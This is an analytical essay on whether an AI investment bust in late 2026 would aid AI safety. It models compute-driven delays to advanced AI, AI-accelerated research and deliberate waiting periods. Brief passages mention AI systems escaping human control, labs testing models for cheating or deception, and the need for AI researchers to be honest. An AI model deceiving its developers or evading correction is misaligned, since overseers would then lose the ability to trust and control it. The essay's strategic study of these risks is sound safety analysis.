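# Whether an AI investment bust would help or harm AI safety

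## What an AI investment bust is and which kinds to tell apart

An AI investment bust is a large, lasting fall in the money available to build and run artificial intelligence. A fall in share prices alone does not qualify, because AI companies can lose trillions of dollars in market value and still buy chips as planned. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI from doing serious harm, disagree about whether a bust would help. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, so less money should slow progress, which might give governments time and make developers less anxious about being overtaken. But a company short of cash may cut safety research, rush out products or end up with a less cautious owner. A bust might also persuade the public that the warnings about AI were hype.

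The companies that matter most are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models. The research group Epoch AI measures the growth of AI, and its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) puts five American labs at the top for compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with huge profits from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and outside investors, so a bust would hit the two pairs very differently.

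### Who pays for frontier AI

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that fund much of their AI building with profits from other businesses. In October 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. It expected them to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Hyperscalers' capital spending had already quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

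*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga 2026), an analysis for the European Central Bank (ECB), found that free cash flow turned negative at most US hyperscalers in 2026. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after it has paid for buildings and equipment. Even the richest firms in the business now borrow to keep building. The ECB also counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on big technology companies' books, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

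Labs without a parent company raise money by selling shares. Investors put $285.9 billion into private US AI companies in 2025, according to a Stanford figure cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market and raised a record sum of more than $93 billion, according to *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026).

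Debt matters most to the neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI chips. They borrow or sell stock to buy chips and equip data centers long before any rent comes in. *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, the best known neocloud, had debt of nearly nine times its equity in the autumn of 2026, and that its interest bill for the second quarter was $640 million, up from $267 million a year earlier. Such a company can have more customers than it can serve and still fail, because it has to refinance its loans even in a bad market.

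These sources of money depend on one another. Labs pay rent to neoclouds and hyperscalers, partly with investors' money, and lenders to the neoclouds count on that rent. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in its own customers and backed some of their data-center loans. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that such circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge.

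### What safety covers

AI safety covers three kinds of harm. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody chose and people can no longer correct or stop them. Catastrophic misuse means that people use AI to do damage on a huge scale, for instance by making a biological weapon or disabling a power grid. Everyday harm includes fraud, bad medical advice, products that exploit lonely or young users, and other harms that AI already causes.

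A bust could affect these harms differently. If it delayed the largest training runs by a year, any loss of control to much more capable systems would probably come later too. Misuse depends more on who can get a dangerous model and what safeguards it has, and models that anyone can already download would remain available. Everyday harm could get worse immediately if companies that need revenue by the next quarter spend less on checking their products. The claim that a bust would be good for safety therefore means little unless it specifies which harm.

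### Money as an input and money as an indicator

When investment falls, labs buy less compute, run fewer experiments and advance more slowly. A fall in investment can also change what people believe about AI. Investors have studied the technology and staked their own money on it, so when they withdraw, an observer may infer that AI is weaker than it looked. That inference changes the observer's forecast but not the pace of development.

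The most common error in this debate is to confuse a bust that reveals technical limits with one that cuts off funding. It usually appears in the claim that "if the bubble pops, advanced AI is further away". A sceptic who thinks today's language models have reached their limits means that the crash would prove those limits exist, while an optimist who thinks the same models need only more chips means that the labs could no longer afford the chips. The two can agree on the claim for some time without noticing that they mean different things.

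The error distorts estimates of a bust's benefits. Suppose someone expects human-level AI in 2030, and after a crash she moves her forecast to 2033, one year because the labs can buy fewer chips and two because she now doubts the technology. If she credits the bust with three extra years to prepare, she overstates its effect by two, because she now thinks AI would have taken those two years longer even without a bust. All three years matter for deciding how urgently to work on safety, but only one counts toward whether the bust helped.

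A thought experiment separates the two effects. If a government refunded every investor the day after the crash, the labs could buy chips again and the input effect would disappear, but anything the crash revealed about the technology would still be true.

How much does a crash reveal? Less than people tend to think, and the reason lies in what a share price contains. Wang and Chen write the price of an asset as

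P = F + B

where F is the fundamental value, meaning the cash that the asset will pay out in future, discounted to today, and B is the bubble component, the extra that buyers pay only because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Prices can fall because B vanishes, which carries no news about what AI can do. They can also fall because the discount rate rises. At 8% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 46 cents today, and at 10% it is worth 39 cents. That is a drop of about 17% with no change at all in anyone's forecast of AI. Only a fall in the expected cash itself is evidence about the technology, and even then it may reflect competition or costs and not capability.

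Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives a rough estimate of how much a crash should change an observer's view of AI progress. Suppose the observer gives a 30% chance that progress is stalling, and thinks a crash is 80% likely if it is stalling and 50% likely if it is not, since new industries often overbuild. After a crash, the chance of a stall should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35), or about 41%. If the crash has obvious causes outside the technology, the two likelihoods are closer together. At 60% and 50%, the chance of a stall rises only to 34%. These inputs are invented, but going from 30% to 80% after a bad month on the stock market would be justified only if such a month were far more likely when progress is stalling than when it is not. Anyone who raises their estimate after a crash should also have lowered it during the boom.

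Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, lists several outside causes of the downturn in autumn 2026: yields near 5% on ten-year US government bonds, a central bank still raising rates, a political backlash against data centers and a scandal that briefly removed Nvidia's chief executive. Croucher concludes that the downturn was a verdict "on how AI is financed" and compares it to the end of the late-1990s telecom boom, when many companies went bankrupt. Demand later caught up and the networks were used, though many of the firms that built them were gone.

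Some of the autumn's evidence is about AI itself. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reported that the chip analysts SemiAnalysis cut their forecasts in November partly because the frontier labs added new subscription and usage revenue more slowly in the third quarter. Revenue is a better indicator than any share price because it comes from what customers pay, but it measures how well AI sells, which can differ from how capable it is.

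### Three test cases

"Bust" covers events so different that a single estimate of their effect would be useless. Three test cases with fixed numbers make the effects comparable. The numbers are all assumptions about research compute, the computing power that the leading labs use to train models and run experiments rather than serve customers. Without a bust, we assume research compute grows 4× a year.

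In a share-price fall, AI valuations drop but spending on compute continues as planned, so growth stays at 4×. In a credit bust, credit becomes scarce. Indebted data-center builders and cash-burning labs fail or are bought, while rich firms keep spending, and growth drops to 2.5× for one year. In a spending collapse, even the richest technology firms cut AI spending sharply, and growth drops to 1.5× for two years. After either slowdown, growth returns to 4×, ignoring any extra growth as the industry recovers.

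| Case | Growth of research compute | Level after one year (start = 1) | Level after two years | Share of the no-bust level after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 4× a year | 4 | 16 | 100% |
| Share-price fall | 4× a year | 4 | 16 | 100% |
| Credit bust | 2.5× for one year, then 4× | 2.5 | 10 | 63% |
| Spending collapse | 1.5× a year for two years | 1.5 | 2.25 | 14% |

Compute keeps growing in every row. When a chip's owner goes bankrupt, creditors sell the chip or a new owner rents it out. New spending adds to the existing stock of chips, and it has to fall a long way before that stock stops growing quickly.

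The spending collapse, in which the labs' compute grows 1.5× a year, corresponds to hyperscalers and everyone else cutting their budgets by roughly two fifths and keeping them down, provided that the labs' share of the world's chips stays the same. World AI compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the stock was 1 when that year began, purchases added 1.6. This estimate assumes that a dollar buys 1.4× as much compute each year, and it ignores the chips that owners retire. If firms then cut their spending by 42% and hold it there, the next year's purchases add 1.6 × 0.58 × 1.4, or 1.3. The stock grows from 2.6 to 3.9, which is 1.5×, and by just under 1.5× the year after. If spending merely stopped growing, the stock would still grow about 1.9× in the first year.

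The baseline of 4× fits Epoch AI's latest figures reasonably well, though none of them measures quite the same thing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a likely range of 4× to 6×. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists an estimate from 18 November 2026 that spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending growth can overstate growth in training compute because it includes compute for serving customers, and understate it because the price per unit of compute is falling.

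It is more doubtful that the leading labs' compute can keep growing 4× a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argued in May 2026 that these labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. If their share is 40% and their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 2.6×, their share would reach 62% after one year and 95% after two, and in the third year they would need more chips than exist. Moving chips from customers to research would let them continue only a little longer. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes the intuition that growth of 3× or 4× a year is unsustainable in an industry this large. On this view, the labs' revenue growth would slow as their products mature, from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50% and less, without a crash. Epoch AI treats this as a starting assumption to weigh against the very fast growth of 2026, not as its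 forecast.

A bust matters less if research compute would have grown more slowly without it. In a credit bust, compute grows 2.5× in a year. This leaves the labs with 63% of the compute they would otherwise have had under the table's 4× baseline, but 83% if the baseline is 3×. The choice of baseline matters less for a spending collapse, because growth of 1.5× is far below either one.

The credit-bust figure of 2.5× is close to the growth of the world's total stock, so using it means assuming that the labs stop gaining share for a year. That assumption could be too mild if a lab itself ran out of cash, or too harsh if the labs bought chips cheaply from failed neoclouds.

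### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Lenders pulled back before share prices collapsed. Worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* (Moadel, 2026) reports that on 8 October shares in CoreWeave, its rival Nebius and the heavily indebted Oracle fell between 5% and 7%, while shares in cloud software companies barely moved. A general loss of faith in AI would presumably have hit the software companies too. Between 6 October and 6 November CoreWeave lost 49.9% of its value and Nebius 47.7%.

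Remarks about spending from two hyperscalers, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, caused shares to fall 11% at CoreWeave and 9% at Nebius on 30 October, according to Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*. If the biggest buyers of compute hold back, neoclouds lose customers and the lenders who trusted those customers.

On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, investors feared new limits on data centers. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% that day and ended 11.9% below its October record, which put it in a correction (a drop of more than 10% from a recent peak). Nvidia fell 9.3% and CoreWeave 9.8%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2% to 4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering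 AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

The worst week came later in the month, when the Nasdaq fell another 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. That week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned (the board reinstated him on 23 November) and Anthropic made its debut on the exchange. *AI股全倒 CoreWeave重挫76%*, by the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), lists 20 technology and AI shares, all of them at least 25% below their peaks as of 19 November. CoreWeave was down 76%, Oracle 68% and Nebius 66%, compared with 39% for Nvidia and 28% for the chip company Broadcom. 林 concludes that the companies with the most debt and the closest ties to data-center spending fell furthest. That is broadly right, but the chip designer Arm fell 60%, so debt cannot explain all of the falls.

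Anthropic's shares, whose price also determines the wealth of some donors to safety research, held up better. They slipped just below their $80 debut price on 24 November, then rose 1% the next day while the big cloud companies fell. One week of trading is weak evidence, but investors who had lost confidence in AI as a whole would have been unlikely to invest $93 billion in one lab during the sell-off.

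Demand for compute also stayed strong. CoreWeave's chief executive said on 10 November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027", and prices for its older chips rose 30% to 50% in a quarter (Thoelcke 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. Executives of indebted companies have a strong incentive to make demand sound high, but higher prices for four-year-old chips are hard to explain without a real shortage.

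Analysts now expect the industry to build less. UBS estimated in early November that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-center capacity expected to open in the US in 2028. SemiAnalysis now projects $758 billion of spending on AI chips in 2028, 28% below its earlier estimate, and $923 billion in 2030, 40% below. It attributed the cuts to the labs' slower revenue and to scarcer debt and equity, especially for projects without a hyperscaler behind them. It cut its forecast for Nvidia's 2030 sales of computing hardware by 66%, because Nvidia sells more to small neoclouds, but did not change its 2027 and 2028 outlook for Amazon's own chip.

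The newest revision, from Bloomberg Intelligence, follows the same pattern. It cut its forecast of neocloud spending up to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, but cut Microsoft's data-center spending by only 11% and Amazon's by 2%, according to *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report of 8 December. Neoclouds and hyperscalers together would still spend about 40% more in 2027 than in 2026, and then 7% to 9% more in 2028. At those rates, the calculation that gave 1.5× for the spending collapse gives world compute growth of about 2.2× in 2027 and 1.8× in 2028, well below the recent 2.6× but well above the collapse case.

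By early December 2026 the sell-off was a share-price fall that had gone part of the way towards a credit bust. Lenders had pulled back, the indebted builders' plans had shrunk by two fifths, and the hyperscalers had trimmed theirs. It was not a full credit bust, because CoreWeave, the weakest large borrower, could still raise money. On 7 December it announced $3 billion of new equity from the trading firm Jane Street, as 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026) reported. The failure of a big neocloud that could not refinance its loans, or the forced sale of a frontier lab, would make it one. The sign of a spending collapse would be a fall in a hyperscaler's budget in dollars, and the December forecasts show only slower growth.

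## Estimating how long a bust would delay advanced AI

A simple model that ties AI capability to compute is the best starting point for estimating how long a loss of investment would delay advanced AI. It implies a delay of about four months from a credit bust, about 1.4 years from a spending collapse and none from a fall in share prices. Its weakness is that it doesn't account for AI speeding up AI research, which began to happen on a noticeable scale in 2026.

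### How compute turns into capability

The model measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research group that tests AI models, times skilled professionals on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. An AI with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the AI works. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

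Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. Their first equation makes the time horizon depend on training compute and algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. If A doubles, a lab needs half as much compute to get the same result. The product A × C is called effective compute, and F can be any smooth function of it.

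The second equation describes how algorithms improve. It comes from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, the chips on which researchers try out ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, A settles at the pace that keeps this ratio constant, which is

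growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

These are logarithmic growth rates, so something that quadruples every year grows at ln 4, or 1.39. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experimental compute both rise in step with a lab's total research compute, R. The equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Between 2018 and 2025 OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew at roughly steady rates, which is only possible in this model if γ stayed constant. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other.

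Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, if research compute grows 4× a year, the horizon should grow 3.4× a year. That means doubling every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured.

### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models that differ only in compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of published models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each includes models of several sizes that its developer trained with nearly the same methods. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores.

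Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all 30 data points and allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope accounted for most of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained, with an R² of 0.906 (a perfect fit would be 1). The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llamas on the same amount of text, which left the large ones short of data for their size. They corrected for this by estimating how much compute an ideally balanced training run would have needed to reach the same quality, which raised R² to 0.949.

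That is decent support from a small sample. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, Llama and Qwen, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better than the straight line. They also test only the first equation. They don't test whether experimental compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress, and most of the later problems come from that assumption.

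Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slowdown. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

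### Delay in the three test cases

OpenAI's projections describe a slowdown that never ends. In the credit bust and the spending collapse, growth returns to normal, so the delay is easier to work out. The years of progress that the labs make during a bust are

length of the bust × ln(reduced growth) / ln(4)

and the delay is the length of the bust minus that amount.

In the credit bust, one year of 2.5× growth gives the labs ln(2.5) / ln(4) = 0.66 years of progress, a delay of 0.34 years, or about four months. In the spending collapse, two years of 1.5× growth give them 2 × 0.29 = 0.58 years of progress, a delay of 1.4 years.

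The delay is also the time the labs would need, at normal growth, to close the gap in compute. The spending collapse leaves them with 14% of the compute they would have had, so their compute must grow 7.1× to close the gap, which takes 1.4 years at 4× a year. The delay therefore depends on how far behind the bust leaves the labs and how fast their compute grows afterwards.

F no longer appears in this calculation because every time horizon corresponds to some amount of effective compute, and a bust delays the horizon by exactly as long as it delays that amount. Someone can think that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, or that returns to compute are diminishing, and still accept the estimates of four months and 1.4 years. Such doubts affect the estimated date of the milestone far more than the estimated delay from a temporary bust.

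A bust would also cause a shorter delay for milestones that were due soon after it began. If a spending collapse cut growth overnight, a milestone six months away would take about 20 months to reach, a delay of 14 months instead of 17. A milestone one month away would slip by only about two and a half months.

### What would shrink or stretch the delay

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the delay in months. The share-price fall stays at zero in every row.

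| Assumption | Credit bust | Spending collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, with 4× growth before and after | 4 | 17 |
| Compute would have grown only 3× a year anyway | 2 | 15 |
| Research staff keep growing 1.6× a year | 3 | 15 |
| Labs raise research from half to three quarters of their compute | 1 | 13 |
| AI assistance speeds progress 1.7× and does not depend on compute growth | 2 | 10 |
| Compute grows only 2× a year after the bust | 8 | 34 |

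The staff row uses an extension from Whitfill and colleagues' appendix, in which algorithmic progress depends on people as well as chips. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6× a year. If hiring continued at that rate while compute growth halved, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. But labs short of money usually stop hiring, so this row probably understates the slowdown.

Moving compute from customers to research can offset nearly all of the delay from a credit bust. A lab that raises research's share of its chips from half to three quarters gets 1.5× as much research compute, which is worth three and a half months of normal growth. This works only once, and it costs revenue. Google or Meta could afford that, but a lab that depends on customers' payments to cover its rent might have to move compute from research to customers instead. Cutting research from half of its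 compute to 40% would add about two months to the delay.

The second equation relates algorithmic progress to the amount of experimental compute. A bust that slows the growth of compute does not remove the chips labs already have, so researchers keep running experiments and the pace of discovery falls only gradually. If λ is 1, so that twice the experiments give twice the progress, labs are three months behind schedule at the end of the credit bust and 13 months behind at the end of the spending collapse. The delays grow to four and 17 months after funding recovers, because slower algorithmic progress during the bust holds back later models.

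If lenders stopped funding projects today, the main effect would be less compute a year or two from now, because of lead times, the gaps between planning a project and using what it produces. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of chips took about half a year, constructing a data center one to two years, upgrading a chip factory about two years, and building a new one four to five. Much of the compute that arrives in 2027 is therefore already under construction, which is why UBS's warning about paused projects concerned capacity due in 2028.

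The same lead times would slow the recovery. If chipmakers cancelled a factory during a spending collapse and funding returned two years later, the factory would not open for several more years. The basic model assumes that growth returns immediately to 4×. If growth instead stayed at 2.5× for one more year, the labs would lose another four months. But cheap chips and unused ideas could produce catch-up growth, which would recover some of the lost time.

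Epoch AI also argued that lead times lengthen by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, so scaling should slow even without a bust. On its extrapolation, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Slower scaling would shrink the loss during a bust, as in the 3× row, but lengthen the recovery, as in the last row. The slowdown has not happened so far. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2× a year when Epoch AI made the argument, and by November 2026 it was growing 3× a year.

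The last row could understate the delay if a crash permanently broke investors' confidence. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper hardware and rising investment, and that investment would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. If only hardware improved, at the 1.4× a year used in the spending collapse calculation, each year would bring about three months of normal progress and so add about nine months of delay. Past booms give this view some support, but AI companies' paying customers make such an outcome less likely here. *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, a forum discussion, includes a rough estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic could each reach $100 billion in revenue without much better models, and use it to pay for about 5 gigawatts of computing at $10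 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. At those prices, Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 works out at roughly 3 gigawatts. Relying on revenue alone would quickly end the 4× growth, but Anthropic would not have to cut its computing.

### Whether compute still sets the pace

The row for AI assistance is the most uncertain and probably the most important. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until AI research can accelerate itself without more chips, a possibility known as a software-only singularity. They assume that research is limited by compute, so more or better researchers, human or artificial, would not help much. This assumption was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now.

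In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's updated task set, calculated that time horizons were growing about 10× a year, up from about 3× a year before 2024. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, also shortened its estimates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that two of them had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

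With the parameter estimates above, research compute would have to grow about 10× a year for horizons to double every four months. Even with cheaper chips, Anthropic's 4× growth in spending would increase compute by perhaps 5× or 6×. Something else must have sped up the growth in horizons.

Measurement error does not seem to explain the rapid growth in AI time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in how long people take and the attempts in which they failed. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models crossed that range easily. Going from 30 minutes to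 five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to 30. The easy range could explain a burst of growth as models passed through it, but it cannot explain rapid growth at horizons of many hours.

Longer horizons are hard to measure. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. In the full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark trend overstates practical ability. At 80% success, extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons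 did. If Naam is right, the powerful systems that people worry about are further off, and a bust has more time to affect them.

The forum post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. Labs had been raising the share of compute used for it from a small base, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share became large. If this shift happened only once, the Whitfill model would still hold in the long run.

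METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

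This evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when models from other labs are included. METR also ruled out training compute, but the Whitfill model gives a large role to experiment compute. Still, the model's main assumption now looks doubtful at one of the most important labs.

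How much AI assistance shortens a bust's delay depends on how it combines with compute. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's findings to estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7× as fast as it would otherwise be. If the extra 0.7 comes from AI researchers who would be just as productive in a bust, a credit bust still loses 0.34 years of progress at the unassisted pace, but the labs make that up in 2.4 months at the faster pace. The delay from a spending collapse is 10 months. If AI assistance instead multiplies whatever progress compute allows, because AI researchers need experiments as much as human ones do, a bust slows assisted progress in the same proportion as unassisted progress. The delays then return to four months for a credit bust and 17 months for a spending collapse.

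METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to both Lorica and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). This favours the first assumption only slightly, because METR was studying a company with fast-growing compute, where the effect of a compute shortage would be hard to see.

If timelines are short, when the bust begins matters more than how AI help and compute combine. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and their previous model gave less than a 4% chance of progress as fast as METR estimated. If they are right, a credit bust in 2027 that mainly cancelled data centers due in 2028 would hardly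 delay that milestone. It could still slow later progress, because even superhuman researchers would have to share a limited number of chips.

### Comparing a bust with a deliberate wait

Labs have begun to slow themselves down on purpose, and the AI Futures Project has estimated the effect. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to do AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed its next big training run by six weeks.

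Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be delayed if a lab's researchers had to wait before using each new AI model. They use the AI Futures Project's latest model, which simulates how AI takes over more and more of a lab's research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the best AI model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They are longer than the wait itself because the rule applies to each new AI model, and slower research on one delays the next.

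*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar figures. A 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions. The six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the chips and researchers stay busy with other work, and very little of the lab's progress depends on starting that one run in November.

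A credit bust would therefore delay advanced AI by about four months, roughly as much as a 60-day wait on every new model would and dozens of times as much as Anthropic's training delay. The comparison is loose because the AI Futures Project's model includes AI speeding up research and the Whitfill model does not. Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock doubt that any of the proposed waits would add that much time. Of the three test cases, only the spending collapse would cause a delay close to that long.

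A funding cut also differs from a waiting rule in that it slows training rather than delaying the use of new models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule under which a lab registers each new version of a model with an auditor and may use it only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. Training continues during the wait. The rule leaves training alone partly because a ban would let better algorithms accumulate unused, causing a jump in capability when training resumed. A bust likewise holds back training runs while researchers keep having ideas. It also leaves a lab free to use its newest model the day training finishes, with no time set aside for testing.

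The rule applies to every lab the law covers, and a regulator could lengthen it if tests turned up problems. A bust hits the labs with the least cash first, and it ends when investors change their minds. Lifland would prefer a cap on the compute labs use for AI research. A cap would resemble a bust more closely, but it would apply to rich and poor labs alike and would not depend on the price of credit.

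As a lab's own AI models account for more of its progress, a waiting rule slows the lab more and a funding cut slows it less. If METR's assessment is right, a bust in 2028 would delay advanced AI less than the same bust would have in 2025, unless AI models doing research need as many chips as human researchers did.

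## Judging what the extra time is worth and how much catch-up growth takes back

A delay of four or 17 months makes AI safer only if researchers use the extra time and the industry does not make up the delay once investment recovers.

### What researchers can do with added months

Some safety work has to happen in sequence. A lab trains a model, looks for signs that it cheats or deceives, then changes the training and trains again. Other work can run in parallel. Ten teams can attack a model's safeguards in different ways in the same week. Adding staff speeds up the parallel work but does little to speed up the sequential work.

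Suppose a project needs six months of sequential experiments and then 24 person-months of work that researchers can divide among themselves. Four researchers would finish in 12 months and twelve in eight, but no team could finish in less than six. If a dangerous model is due in nine months, hiring more researchers can get the project done in time, but if it is due in five, the project can finish first only if the model is delayed.

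According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic is delaying training by six weeks and moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. A hundred people do about 11 person-years of work in six weeks, but experiments that must be run one after another gain only six weeks.

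A third kind of work needs the newest models. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's plan for AI safety, puts heavy weight on access to frontier technology, because a lab that falls behind cannot study the systems that matter most. A bust delays those systems, so researchers who need them have to wait, while those who study today's models gain the whole delay as extra research time.

### Why a later month may be worth more

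Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from current models.

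AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues more generally that time is worth more late in AI development, when models are more powerful and people know better what a dangerous one looks like. Governments may also be more prepared to act by then.

AI help makes the extra time more valuable. If safety researchers got the 1.7× boost that the AI Futures Project estimates for Anthropic as a whole, they would do about 20 months of unaided work in a year. Sequential work would gain less, because researchers would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

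Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, takes this much further in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years. But those AI researchers must already be honest and cooperative, which is much of the goal of alignment research.

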